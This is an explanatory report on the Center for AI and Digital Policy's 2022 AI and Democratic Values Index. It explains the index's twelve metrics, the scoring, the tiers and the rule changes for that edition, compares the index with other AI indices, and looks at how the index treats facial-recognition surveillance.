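# The 2022 edition of the AI and Democratic Values Index: how it rates 75 countries and how to use its ratings

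## What the 2022 edition is and how it scores a country

The AI and Democratic Values Index is a yearly report that rates governments on how well their artificial intelligence policies fit human rights and democratic norms. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit in Washington, researches and publishes it. For the 2022 edition, which came out on 10 April 2023, CAIDP's researchers wrote a narrative report on each of 75 countries. They also answered the same twelve questions about every country with "yes", "partially" or "no", and the answers add up to a score between 0 and 12. CAIDP groups countries with similar scores into tiers.

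The index rates countries on what their governments do. The executive summary of the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023) focuses on human rights, the rule of law and democratic governance. It leaves out patents, publications, investment and effects on employment, which the Center considers important for the AI economy but outside its subject. A low score therefore doesn't indicate a weak AI industry. For example, China has a strong AI industry but scored 5.0 out of 12 in the first edition.

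### CAIDP and the surveys before the index

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) says it assesses national AI policies, trains AI policy leaders and promotes democratic values for AI. Its promotional work matters to anyone who cites a rating, because CAIDP campaigns on some of the subjects it scores. InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)*, a profile on a website about advocacy groups, mentions a 2022 campaign to outlaw facial surveillance. According to the profile, CAIDP began in July 2020 as a project of the Michael Dukakis Institute under Marc Rotenberg, who had led the Electronic Privacy Information Center since 1994. The index's funders include the Craig Newmark and Patrick J. McGovern foundations.

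In the preface to the first edition, the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), Rotenberg traces the idea for the index to *Privacy and Human Rights*, a survey that privacy advocates started in the 1990s, before the Center existed. The advocates started from the US State Department's annual human rights reports, which had a single question about privacy, and added their own questions and research. Their survey grew from a couple of dozen hand-stapled pages to more than 1,100 pages and 6,000 footnotes in the last edition, in 2006. At first they left readers to judge each country's practices, and they developed ratings and rankings later.

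Volunteers put together the first edition of the AI and Democratic Values Index in a few months of 2020. It covered 30 countries: the 25 largest economies and five "high impact" cases (Estonia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and Singapore).

### Which edition is which

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) gives the web page for each edition the same title, so only the year distinguishes them, but CAIDP has not used the year consistently. *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2022) covers 2021, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023) covers 2022 and *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2024) covers 2023. Until then, CAIDP mostly named an edition after the year it covered. CAIDP announces in a note on the page for the next edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025), that from 2025 the name follows the year of publication.

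| Year covered | Released | Countries | Other names in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | December 2020 | 30 | AI Social Contract Index 2020 |
| 2021 | 21 February 2022 | 50 | |
| 2022 | 10 April 2023 | 75 | "The 2023 Edition", in its own summary |
| 2023 | 4 April 2024 | 80 | "CAIDP 2024 Report", in a UNESCO official's endorsement |
| 2024 | 3 April 2025 | 80 | CAIDP Index 2025 |
| 2025 | by May 2026 | 90 | CAIDP AI Index 2026 |

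A reference to "the 2023 index" can therefore mean either of two reports. The one that covers 75 countries is the edition described here. The safest citation gives both the year covered and the release date. CAIDP's 2025 page also dates the first edition to 2021, although the report itself is dated December 2020.

CAIDP's count of the research team also varies by document. It reports "almost 200 participants from more than 60 countries" in the executive summary and more than 200 experts in almost 60 countries on the web page for the same edition, so the two sources support only an approximate figure of about 200 people from about 60 countries.

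### The norms behind the questions

Most of the twelve questions compare a country with a text that governments or regulators have already agreed.

The OECD AI Principles date from May 2019 and are part of a recommendation that the OECD (2024) calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The G20 leaders drew on the OECD principles for their own AI Principles in June 2019. CAIDP accepts endorsement of either set, so China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which are not OECD members, received full marks on this point in 2020.

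CAIDP uses the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a second baseline. The declaration does not mention AI, but CAIDP expects many disputes over AI policy to depend on the rights it sets out.

The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a non-binding global standard. According to Research ICT Africa's *Designing a rights-based global index on responsible AI*, all 193 UNESCO member states adopted it in late 2021. In the 2022 edition, CAIDP introduced a metric for implementation of the Recommendation. A metric for endorsement would distinguish hardly any countries.

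The Global Privacy Assembly is the international conference of data protection authorities, with over 140 members from more than 90 countries, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *GPA 2025* (2025). In 2018, under an earlier name, it adopted a declaration with six guiding principles for protecting human rights as AI develops. The Assembly's *AIWG Annual Report 2025* (2025) describes these principles as core values. A 2020 resolution set out a dozen steps for accountability, including human rights impact assessments. CAIDP added a third text, on facial recognition, for the 2022 edition.

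Two other documents in the original list came from people or organisations connected to the index. Rotenberg helped to draft the Universal Guidelines for AI, a 2018 declaration that more than 60 organisations and 300 experts endorsed. The Social Contract for the Age of AI came from the Boston Global Forum, whose chair, Michael Dukakis, also founded the institute that then housed CAIDP. Neither text has a procedure for countries to sign up. Two of the twelve questions in 2020 measured governments against these documents, so the total score that year was not purely a test against international norms.

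### The twelve metrics

CAIDP explained its method at length in the 2020 edition. The table below shortens the questions from that edition's methodology chapter and applies the changes CAIDP listed in its 2022 summary. Because the table is a reconstruction, anyone quoting a metric word for word should take it from the evaluation pages of the 2022 volume.

| No. | Question | What decides the mark |
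|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has the country endorsed the OECD AI Principles? | Endorsement of the OECD or the G20 version |
| 2 | Is it implementing them? | Evidence from the OECD, governments, news and NGOs; no country got a yes in 2020, four did in 2022 |
| 3 | Has it endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | Endorsement |
| 4 | Is it implementing the Declaration? | Outside human rights ratings; from 2022, the Freedom House label of Free, Partly Free or Not Free |
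| 5 | Is there a process for meaningful public participation in national AI policy? | The quality of the opportunity |
| 6 | Can the public readily get documents on AI policy and practice? | Whether documents are available, complete and accurate |
| 7 | Is there an independent agency or mechanism for AI oversight? | A body that already exists, and its quality and breadth |
| 8 | Does the national AI policy name fairness, accountability, transparency, the rule of law and fundamental rights as goals? | Explicit mention; partial coverage earns a partially |
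| 9 | Does the law give people a right to algorithmic transparency? | Coverage by EU data protection law or the Council of Europe's updated privacy convention, or a national law |
| 10 | Has the country supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | No yes possible in 2020; a partially for restricting certain uses of AI |
| 11 | Is it implementing the UNESCO Recommendation? (In 2020: has it supported the Social Contract for the Age of AI?) | In 2020, no yes possible; a partially for similar policies |
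| 12 | Has its data protection authority backed the Global Privacy Assembly's AI resolutions? | In 2020, sponsoring both texts for a yes, one for a partially |

Row 11 involves an inference. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)'s online map of the 2022 results, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, still has twelve metrics, so the UNESCO question must have replaced an older one. That was most likely the Social Contract, because Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, lists UNESCO implementation as number 11, the Social Contract's old position. The Universal Guidelines had also been dropped by 2026, when a treaty on AI was number 10, but CAIDP did not list their removal among the changes for 2022.

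Some of the rules are narrower than the questions suggest. On question 9, "algorithmic transparency" means a person's right to learn the logic, factors and data behind a decision about them. In 2020 researchers gave a yes to every country under the European rules and left the question of whether anyone could use the right to a later review. On question 12, they checked whether a country's authority had sponsored either of two Assembly resolutions. Japan, Korea, Australia and Spain all received a no in 2020 because their authorities had sponsored neither, which does not show that they opposed them. CAIDP suggested that the Assembly let members endorse its resolutions in later years, so that ratings could reflect later support.

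### From marks to a score

A yes is worth 1 point, a partially 0.5 and a no 0. Every metric has the same weight:

score = (number of yes marks) + 0.5 × (number of partially marks)

In the 2020 edition, for example, Germany received a "partially" on questions 2, 10 and 11 and a "yes" on the other nine.

9 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 10.5

Germany's score was the highest of 2020 and the highest possible. The researchers had decided that no country qualified for a yes on questions 2, 10 or 11, so 1.5 of the 12 points were out of reach. This 2020 score should not be cited as Germany's rating in the 2022 edition.

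Equal weighting means that countries with quite different records can have the same total. Australia and the United Kingdom both scored 8.5 in 2020. Australia had six yes marks, five partiallys and one no, while the UK had eight yes marks, one partially and three noes. A reader interested in public participation in AI policy would need to look at the marks on question 5, where Australia had a yes and the UK had a no.

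Users can check a country's score by adding up its marks. In the 2020 edition, four of the thirty countries have discrepancies. Italy's marks in the grid add up to 9.5, but its printed score is 9.0. Russia's add up to 6.0, but its printed score is 5.0. A score of 6.0 would have put Russia a tier higher, level with Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Poland has 7.0 in the grid and 6.5 in the ranking a page or two later, while Turkey has 5.0 in the grid and 5.5 in the ranking. These errors don't prove that the 2022 scores contain similar ones, but the check is worth making because it takes only a minute per country.

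The 2022 map uses only yes, partially and no. In 2020, researchers could also enter a fourth code, U, where the evidence on implementation was unclear, and it counted as zero until better evidence arrived. The published grid contains no U, and an outsider cannot tell whether no case was unclear or the unclear cases were recorded as noes.

### Who assigns the marks, and on what evidence

CAIDP's own researchers score the countries. For the first edition, the whole team discussed draft country reports at weekly meetings and spent several sessions on the method itself. Outside experts then commented. Rotenberg (2021), in *Digital Humanism Lecture*, counted more than 20 researchers and 25 outside reviewers. By the 2022 edition the team was about ten times as large, with Karine Caunes as editor-in-chief, and CAIDP reviewed and revised the scores of countries it had covered before. Several reviewers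 wanted a more detailed treatment of human rights, and there were also requests for more on immigration and criminal justice. CAIDP put these off to the next edition.

The evidence consists of public government documents, OECD reporting, news articles, and reports by think tanks and campaign groups, which researchers find mostly by searching online. The 2020 team deferred to Freedom House, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International on human rights in general. The team could read a dozen languages but preferred English texts and used machine translation for some others. It acknowledged that a country without English documents is harder to assess. The 2020 methodology chapter does not describe any procedure for two people to score a country separately and compare results. That is a real gap for judgements such as whether participation is "meaningful", and group discussion only partly fills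 it.

Users can check a mark against the country report. Each report ends with a short "Evaluation", but CAIDP warns that this summary does not follow the metrics exactly. For example, the UK's 2020 evaluation describes public participation as encouraged, but the UK is marked no on question 5 in the grid. Anyone defending or disputing a mark therefore has to go back to the body of the report and its footnotes.

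Marks for endorsement are easier to defend than marks for implementation. Endorsement is usually a public act with a date, and two researchers will rarely disagree about whether it happened. Saudi Arabia was the exception in 2020. It had not endorsed the Universal Declaration, but it was marked "partially" because it belongs to the United Nations and has recognised certain human rights obligations. Implementation has no comparable date and no natural unit of measurement, and governments publish far more about what they intend than about what they have done. The 2020 team found the OECD's own reporting on its principles "mostly anecdotal and inconclusive". In the World Privacy Forum's *WPF commends CAIDP's AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022), Pam Dixon, who contributed to the first two editions, described the problem as comparing strategies "on the books" with strategies "on the ground".

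The 2020 marks show that the researchers could at first do little about it. On question 2, implementation of the OECD AI Principles, Kazakhstan got a "no" and the other 29 countries got a "partially", including Rwanda, Singapore, Taiwan and Thailand, which had not endorsed the principles. The question therefore added half a point to nearly every score and hardly affected the order. For some countries, much of the total came from statements. China got its three full points for endorsing the G20 principles, endorsing the Universal Declaration and naming the right goals in its AI policy.

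## How to compare countries and years with the tiers

Countries with the same total can have very different marks, and sorting the totals into tiers hides more detail. CAIDP used five tiers in both 2020 and 2026, from Tier I for the closest alignment with democratic values to Tier V for the weakest.

The twelve questions are marked in half-point steps, so only 25 total scores are possible. In 2020 the scores ran from 2.5 to 10.5, a range with 17 possible values. If the 2022 edition's 75 countries fell within the same range, more than four on average would share each score. An exact rank therefore means little, and a tier better shows where a country stands. But two countries half a point apart can fall in different tiers.

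CAIDP gives no tier cut-offs in the executive summary or the press release for the 2022 edition. In 2020, China scored 5.0 and was in Tier IV, according to Rotenberg (2021), while countries with 6.0 were in Tier III, so Tier III began at either 5.5 or 6.0 that year. Applying that cut-off to 2022 would be a mistake, because CAIDP changed some of the questions and some of the marking in between.

A country's tier may depend on more than its total score. In a talk on the 2026 edition, Rotenberg said that countries that exclude civil society from AI policy cannot reach Tier I. Under the scoring formula, a country that gets a "no" on public participation loses one point and can still score 11, which is more than Germany's winning score in 2020. Either Tier I now starts above 11, or CAIDP applies an extra condition, or Rotenberg was describing what tends to happen. Nothing in the 2022 summary or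 release suggests such a condition for that year.

### Placements in the 2022 edition

Canada, Japan, Korea and Colombia ranked highest among the 75 countries, according to the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Updated AI Index Ranks Policies and Practices in 75 Countries* (2023). The center does not give their scores there or say whether they tied.

The release and the summary also omit the tiers of the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, India and China, and neither names a country in the lowest tier, so they cannot support a claim such as "the US was in Tier II in 2022". Readers who need one of these placements can find it in the ratings in the 2022 volume and check the total against the marks on CAIDP's online map.

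Rotenberg's talks in 2021 and 2026 supply some placements for other editions:

| Country | 2020 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Tier III | Tier III |
| United Kingdom | Tier not given (score 8.5) | Tier I |
| Germany | Tier I | Tier II |
| France | Tier II | Tier II |
| India | Tier not given | Tier IV |
| China | Tier IV | Tier IV |

You can't reliably infer a country's 2022 tier from its tiers in earlier and later editions. The United States was in Tier III in both 2020 and 2026, yet Rotenberg described its 2026 placement as a fall, so it must have stood higher at some point in between. He attributed the 2020 placement to an opaque policy process and the lack of a privacy law, but the 2026 placement to the Trump administration's withdrawal from international commitments and its repeal of the Biden executive order on AI.

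At the bottom of the 2020 ranking was Kazakhstan, with 2.5. Rotenberg named no Tier V country in 2026.

### The rule changes for 2022

**Implementation of the UNESCO Recommendation became a metric.** The Center for AI and Digital Policy presents the metric as a way to assess progress towards human-centric and trustworthy AI. It focuses on what governments are doing now. It probably also replaced the Social Contract question, on which no country could get a "yes".

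In its release, CAIDP listed the beginning of UNESCO implementation among the highlights of 2022, so researchers were marking work that had barely started. A year later CAIDP changed the metric again to bring "more granularity", according to its *Updated AI Index Ranks Policies and Practices in 80 Countries* (2024). By 2025 it was treating use of UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology, which assesses how prepared a country is, as a sign of progress. A government can complete this assessment before it changes any law or practice, so the metric may give a country credit for its activity even if it doesn't yet have safeguards in place.

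**Canada, France, Japan and Korea received top marks for implementing the OECD AI Principles.** CAIDP gave them these marks because all four played a leading part in drawing up and implementing the first worldwide AI policy framework. More than 50 governments had endorsed the OECD or G20 principles by then, but the summary lists only these four as receiving top marks.

Half of that reason is about past diplomacy. Helping to write the principles in 2019 does not show that a government applied them in 2022, and a country that had no part in the drafting can never make up for it. The reason also blurs the distinction CAIDP drew carefully in 2020 between supporting a norm and carrying it out. In CAIDP's defence, it does mention implementation as well as development, and the old marking was close to useless because it gave nearly every country a "partially".

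CAIDP does not explain in the summary what any of the four governments did to implement the principles, or what a fifth country would have to do to join them. The four marks may all be deserved, but anyone who wants to cite one as evidence of good practice should first look for that practice in the country report.

**The mark for implementing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights now follows the ratings of Freedom House**, an American organisation that assesses political rights and civil liberties around the world. CAIDP describes the change as part of an effort to "normalize scores across key metrics". Presumably, a country rated "Free" gets a yes, "Partly Free" a partially and "Not Free" a no.

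Of the changes, this one most clearly improves consistency, because two researchers who look up the same label will enter the same mark. The label also reflects a country's present condition rather than its old promises. But it isn't about AI, and Freedom House alone now decides one twelfth of the score, whereas the 2020 team also drew on Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. Anyone who disputes Freedom House's view of a country will also dispute this part of CAIDP's score.

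The mark is also coarse, because it depends only on which category Freedom House puts a country in. If a country's record gets worse but Freedom House still rates it Partly Free, its mark stays the same. A small decline that moves the country into a lower category takes half a point off its mark.

**CAIDP reviewed and revised the scores of countries it had covered before.** CAIDP says it did this because AI policies and practices had developed during the past year. A yearly index needs such revisions, but a country's total doesn't show whether its score changed because of a new policy, a new rule or a researcher's reassessment of old evidence.

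CAIDP mentions two smaller changes only in the release. Researchers harmonised the headings of the country reports, so the reports are easier to compare. They also systematically considered regional frameworks, which could raise a country's marks because of something the European Union or the African Union had done, even if the national government had done nothing new.

### How far one mark can move a country

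One researcher's judgement on one question can determine a country's tier. Under the 2020 rules, a country with a score of 5.0 was in Tier IV. Changing one "no" to a "yes" would raise its score to 6.0 and move it to Tier III. Changing the "no" to a "partially" would raise the score to 5.5, and the country's tier would then depend on whether Tier III began at 5.5 or 6.0.

Several rule changes can add up. Imagine one of the four countries with top marks on the OECD question, and suppose that it has 6.5 points from the nine questions other than OECD implementation, human rights implementation and question 11. Under the old rules it has a "partially" on the first two and a "no" on the Social Contract. Under the new ones it gets a "yes" for its part in the OECD principles, a "yes" because Freedom House calls it Free, and a "partially" for early work on the UNESCO Recommendation:

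Old rules: 6.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 7.5

New rules: 6.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 9.0

The country has gained 1.5 points, at least one of them without any new policy. These figures are invented, but the rules allow each step.

The changes also raised the highest possible score, which was 10.5 in 2020. If researchers could give a full "yes" on UNESCO implementation in 2022, and the question on the Universal Guidelines for AI still allowed no more than a "partially", the maximum rose to 11.5 for Canada, France, Japan and Korea, and to 11.0 for a country that kept a "partially" on OECD implementation. Other countries could therefore have overtaken Germany, which scored the maximum in 2020, even if it lost no points.

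### The leaders from one edition to the next

The table draws on announcements by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and on Rotenberg's talks. The leaders for 2021 come from CAIDP's *Updated Index Ranks AI Policies and Practices in 50 Countries* (2022).

| Year covered | Countries rated | Named at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | Germany |
| 2021 | 50 | Canada, Germany, Italy, Korea |
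| 2022 | 75 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia |
| 2023 | 80 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Colombia, Slovenia, Netherlands |
| 2024 ("CAIDP Index 2025") | 80 | Canada, Japan, Korea, Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| 2025 ("CAIDP AI Index 2026") | 90 | Canada, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom |

The Center for AI and Digital Policy offers the 2026 edition in three volumes. The 2026 row lists the countries that Rotenberg placed in Tier I, whereas the rows for 2021 to 2024 come from headlines, which may not include every country in the top tier. Korea is missing from Rotenberg's list after four years among the leaders, and he did not say which tier it was in.

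Japan joined the leaders in the same edition in which CAIDP raised its OECD mark by half a point for past diplomacy. Canada and Korea received the same increase and stayed among the leaders, while Germany and Italy did not receive it and dropped off the list. This pattern is consistent with the increase having changed the order at the top. But the increase can't be the whole explanation, because France also received it and was not among the leaders, and Colombia was among them without it.

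The countries at the top can also change because the index has added countries, as Colombia's case suggests. The Boston Global Forum's *The AI Social Contract Index, A New Report That Ranks AI Policies* (2020) explains that CAIDP picked the first 30 countries mainly by the size of their economies. Neither Colombia nor Slovenia was among them, so CAIDP had no 2020 score for either, and their later appearance at the top doesn't show that they overtook Germany after 2020.

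Claims about regions need the same caution. According to Tech Policy Press' *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index*, 64% of the countries with meaningful AI policies are in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania. That figure depends partly on how many countries CAIDP assesses in those regions, so it doesn't show what share of their governments do well.

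Later rule changes affect the most recent rows. By 2026 CAIDP had a metric for endorsing the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Rotenberg cited the treaty among the strengths of five of the six Tier I countries, including the United Kingdom. The credit is for a new act rather than old diplomacy, but no government could have earned it in 2022. CAIDP, which campaigned for the treaty and contributed to its drafting, now scores governments on whether they support it.

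Even an undisputed placement can have competing explanations. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, suggested that laws passed by individual states may have kept the United States in the middle of the 2026 ranking. Rotenberg stressed the federal government's retreat. Both could be right if the federal retreat lowered the country's ranking and state laws kept it from falling further. Readers would need the marks on each question to judge how much either mattered.

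A reader comparing 2020 with 2022 can remove most of the effect of the new rules by leaving out questions 2, 4, 11 and 12. CAIDP's list of changes for 2022 does not include the other eight. Germany scored 7.5 out of 8 on those in 2020, with a "yes" on seven and a "partially" on the Universal Guidelines. If its marks on the 2022 map also add up to 7.5, those eight questions did not contribute to its drop out of the leaders. This method can't correct for cases where CAIDP reassessed old evidence, but it takes only a few minutes and removes the largest distortions.

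### Why other indices put the United States and China first

CAIDP did not name the United States or China among its leaders for 2022, but the first edition of the AGILE Index, which evaluates AI governance, ranked them first and second of 14 countries. The United States also came first of 181 countries in Oxford Insights' *Government AI Readiness Index 2022*.

These results are compatible because the indices measure different things. The Oxford index measures whether a government could use AI in its public services. Its criteria include data governance, procurement systems that can handle AI contracts and a public workforce with basic AI knowledge, according to *Are we ready for AI?* (Levy Yeyati, 2025). A government can have all of these and still give its citizens no say in how it uses AI.

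The AGILE Index is closer to CAIDP's subject, since it covers the instruments of AI governance and their effectiveness. But it also scores a country's level of AI development, which helps the two countries with the largest AI industries. CAIDP deliberately leaves out AI development and asks about public participation, independent oversight and human rights, where a strong industry earns no points.

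Such disagreement is normal. Levy Yeyati compared five indices of AI and digital readiness and found an average correlation of 0.47 (1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated). When he added the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI, the average fell to 0.33. Across the seven indices, India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, China's were 31 apart, and the United States' were 4 apart. Some of the spread comes from differences in timing and in the countries covered.

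He did not include CAIDP's index. The most similar index in his sample is the Global Index on Responsible AI, which is also based on human rights. Its scores had a correlation of −0.44 with Stanford's measure of AI vibrancy, which tracks research and notable models, so countries with stronger AI research tended to score somewhat lower on it. CAIDP's scores might well show a similar pattern, but he did not test this.

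Levy Yeyati also warns that governments "invest for the index", for example by publishing polished strategies to raise their scores. CAIDP's scoring is open to this because a government can earn a full point by naming fairness, accountability and the other listed goals in its AI policy, which is far easier than setting up an independent oversight body for the same point. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) partly addresses this by reducing a country's final score for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. CAIDP's formula only adds points, so a harmful system lowers a country's score only if the country loses a mark for it on one of the twelve questions.

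Researchers can avoid the tier cut-offs by using the total score out of 12. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) does this in a composite score out of 10. It averages CAIDP's score with up to six other measures, including the Oxford Insights rank, and uses the average as one of six equally weighted parts of the composite. Half a point from CAIDP changes a country's composite score by only about 0.01, although it could change the country's tier. The method counts some things twice, because it also scores countries on whether they have an AI regulator, which overlaps with CAIDP's question on independent oversight.

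## How to read its treatment of facial recognition and surveillance

The 2022 edition covers facial recognition in three places: a finding, a recommendation and a metric. In the finding and the recommendation, CAIDP opposes facial surveillance, meaning the use of facial recognition to identify or track people in public spaces. Only the metric counts directly towards a country's score, and it measures whether the country's data protection authority has backed certain international resolutions. You therefore can't tell from a country's total whether its police scan faces in the street.

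### The finding and the recommendation

The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) calls facial surveillance a "red line", meaning a use of AI that should be banned, in a heading of its 2022 summary. CAIDP is milder in the paragraph under that heading, where it reports that facial recognition on a general population has caused widespread controversy and that many NGOs want to prohibit it. CAIDP makes its own demand in its fifth recommendation, that countries "must halt the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance".

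Both passages appear word for word in the 2020 edition, so they are better cited as the standing position of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) than as findings about 2022. CAIDP's release has only a one-line highlight on facial surveillance that year, "Opposition to Facial Surveillance Remains".

The recommendation is also narrower than a ban on all facial recognition. In the preface to the 2020 edition, Rotenberg calls unlocking a phone with your face "a wonderful innovation" and face surveillance in public spaces "an Orwellian nightmare". CAIDP doesn't define "mass surveillance" in the summary, so a police force could say that its use is targeted and falls outside the recommendation.

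A country loses no points for ignoring the recommendation. Question 10, on the Universal Guidelines for AI, came closest to rewarding a country for following it. The Center for AI and Digital Policy gave efforts to prohibit face surveillance as an example of the limits that could earn a "partially", worth half a point, in 2020. But a country could earn the same half point by restricting something else, such as social scoring. This 2020 scoring rule may still have applied in 2022.

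### What the Assembly's resolution asks for

In October 2020 the Global Privacy Assembly told two of its working groups to develop common principles for facial recognition. Its *Resolution on Principles and Expectations for the Appropriate Use of Personal Information* (2022), which CAIDP added to question 12, contains those principles.

The principles apply to developers, suppliers and users of facial recognition, in both public and private organisations, including police forces. They cover verification, in which software compares a face with one stored template to confirm who someone is, and identification, in which it searches a database for an unknown face. They apply to both live cameras and old footage.

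| Principle | What an organisation should do |
|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Document the legal grounds for capturing a face and for the database it searches |
| Reasonableness, necessity and proportionality | Show that the technology works for its purpose and that less intrusive means would not do, before buying it |
| Protection of human rights | Assess the impact on rights, differences in accuracy between groups and the "chilling effect" on free expression and association |
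| Transparency | Tell people in plain language; a sign alone will generally not be enough |
| Accountability | Train staff, audit the system and let people challenge decisions about them |
| Data protection principles | Limit purposes and storage, and in general delete templates that match nobody immediately |

Some of this would be demanding for a police force. It shouldn't call the system necessary just because it is convenient. It should set in advance the minimum benefit needed to keep using the system, and it should treat a match as a possible lead, not as conclusive evidence.

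But the principles are recommendations, worded with "should" throughout, though the Assembly notes that many are already legal requirements in some members' jurisdictions. The Assembly doesn't prohibit any use itself, but it warns organisations that several data protection authorities, including all those in the European Economic Area, have proposed bans on recognising people in publicly accessible spaces. It also leaves the role of governments in making and enforcing the rules outside the document's scope, even though CAIDP rates governments partly by this document.

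### What a country had to do to earn the mark

In 2020, a country got a "yes" if its authority had sponsored both of the Assembly's earlier texts, a "partially" if it had sponsored one, and a "no" if the country wasn't represented at the Assembly. The resolution on facial recognition brought the number of texts to three, and CAIDP doesn't explain in the summary or the release how many a country now needed to sponsor for a "yes".

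Seven authorities sponsored the new resolution: those of Australia, Canada, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the province of Ontario, and the EU's European Data Protection Supervisor. Another sixteen co-sponsored it, including the national authorities of France, the Netherlands, Norway, Korea, Colombia and Argentina, and regional ones such as Catalonia's. Neither list includes an American or Chinese authority. CAIDP's notes on the two older texts refer to the lists of co-sponsors as well as the main sponsors or authors, so co-sponsoring probably counts.

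Combining the 2020 marks with the new names gives a rough idea of where countries stood:

| Texts sponsored, out of three | Examples |
|---|---|
| 3 | Canada, United Kingdom |
| 2 | France, Germany, Italy, Switzerland |
| 1 | Australia, Japan, Korea, Netherlands |
| 0 | China, United States |

Canada and the United Kingdom should have a "yes" under any likely rule, and China and the United States a "no". The ratings of the countries in between depend on the rule. If a "yes" required endorsing all three texts and one was enough for a "partially", Germany and Italy fell by half a point while Japan and Korea rose by the same amount. This one-point swing between countries near the top of the ranking comes from which texts they endorsed.

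The list includes the authorities of all four countries at the top in 2022 (Canada, Japan, Korea and Colombia), but not the national authorities of Germany or Italy. The new text may therefore have helped to change which countries came top, along with the new marks for implementing the OECD principles. The text can't explain the whole change, because France's authority is also on the list.

According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, more than 120 authorities adopted the resolution, about five times as many as sponsored or co-sponsored it.

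### Country reports compared with their marks

The authority that sponsors a resolution usually does not control the police. In many countries it is independent of the government by design, and the more independent it is, the less readers can infer from its support about what the government does. The 2020 edition, which has full country reports alongside the marks, shows how far a government's conduct can differ from what the authority supports, although question 12 did not yet include the text on facial recognition.

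| Country | What the 2020 volume describes | Question 10 (limits on certain uses) | Question 12 (Assembly resolutions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Live facial recognition by London's police | No | Yes | 8.5 |
| United States | A bill in Congress to ban police use; exports of facial surveillance technology | Partially | No | 7.5 |
| Taiwan | Use by police, banks and airports; a railway trial that left it out | No | No | 5.5 |
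| China | Chongqing, which had overtaken London as the most surveilled city | No | No | 5.0 |
| Thailand | A police pilot in Bangkok that checks faces against arrest warrants | No | No | 3.5 |

**The United Kingdom** is the clearest example of a country that got a good mark while actively using facial recognition. Its 2020 country report covers the Metropolitan Police's decision to start using live facial recognition in London and campaigners' protests, and mentions long-standing criticism of the country's many surveillance cameras. The UK still got full marks on question 12 and came in Tier II.

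The same thing happened in the year the 2022 edition covers. The Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition six times in 2022, four of them at Oxford Circus, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police ramps up facial recognition despite ongoing concerns*. These were its first deployments since February 2020. In October 2022, the month the UK's Information Commissioner sponsored the Assembly's resolution, Cambridge researchers published an audit of three deployments by British police. All three failed to meet "minimum ethical and legal standards", according to the University of Cambridge's *UK police fail to meet 'legal and ethical standards'* (2022).

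Later editions have the same gap on a larger scale. Police cameras scanned about 4.7 million faces in the UK in 2024, according to the campaign group Liberty, cited in *UK facial recognition roll out sparks rights group alarm over privacy* in The Sun (Malaysia). CAIDP named the UK among its leaders that year. In slides for a talk at Ivey Business School on the 2026 edition, Rotenberg's reasons for placing the UK in Tier I include its AI Safety Institute and its AI safety summit, but not facial recognition.

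**The United States** shows the reverse problem, that a country could restrict the technology without raising its score. The bill described in its 2020 report would have barred federal agencies from acquiring or using biometric surveillance technology, and required states and local authorities to adopt similar bans to get federal police funding. It would have been one of the strictest laws in the world on police use, but it might not have raised the US score on question 10 or question 12. The US already had the highest mark available on question 10, a "partially". Its "no" on question 12 would have stayed the same because the bill had nothing to do with sponsoring resolutions.

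Taiwan's railway administration left facial recognition out of a surveillance trial in 2019 because of privacy concerns, while Bangkok's police were testing it at crime hotspots. Yet Taiwan and Thailand both got a "no" on both questions. China did too, and Japan and Korea got a "no" on question 12, so a "no" on that question can't be used to separate democracies from authoritarian states on surveillance.

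CAIDP campaigns against facial surveillance, but its scoring of countries on the issue is far more lenient than its recommendation. A writer could reasonably cite a "yes" on question 12 as evidence that a country's regulator supports the Assembly's principles. The country report and its footnotes are better sources for claims about police practice.

### UNESCO's wording on surveillance and social scoring

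The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is closer to the position of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) than the Assembly's resolution is. It advises against using AI systems for social scoring (rating people on their behaviour) or mass surveillance. In its release for the 2021 edition, CAIDP announced that the Recommendation had "banned" both. That is too strong, because governments are not legally bound to follow the Recommendation.

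The 2022 edition has a metric for implementing the Recommendation, so a country could in principle lose points on it for mass surveillance. CAIDP doesn't explain in its summary whether researchers considered surveillance when they scored this metric, or whether a country could offset it with progress on other parts of the Recommendation, which is long. Unless the country report makes this clear, a good score on the metric is weak evidence that a government has given up mass surveillance.

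### The case for a ban

In the foreword to the 2020 edition, Michael Dukakis argues that authoritarian governments already use facial recognition to monitor protest and that such systems "will be difficult to dismantle." If he is right, safeguards added after a system is built may come too late, and a government that behaves well today could build a system that its successors abuse.

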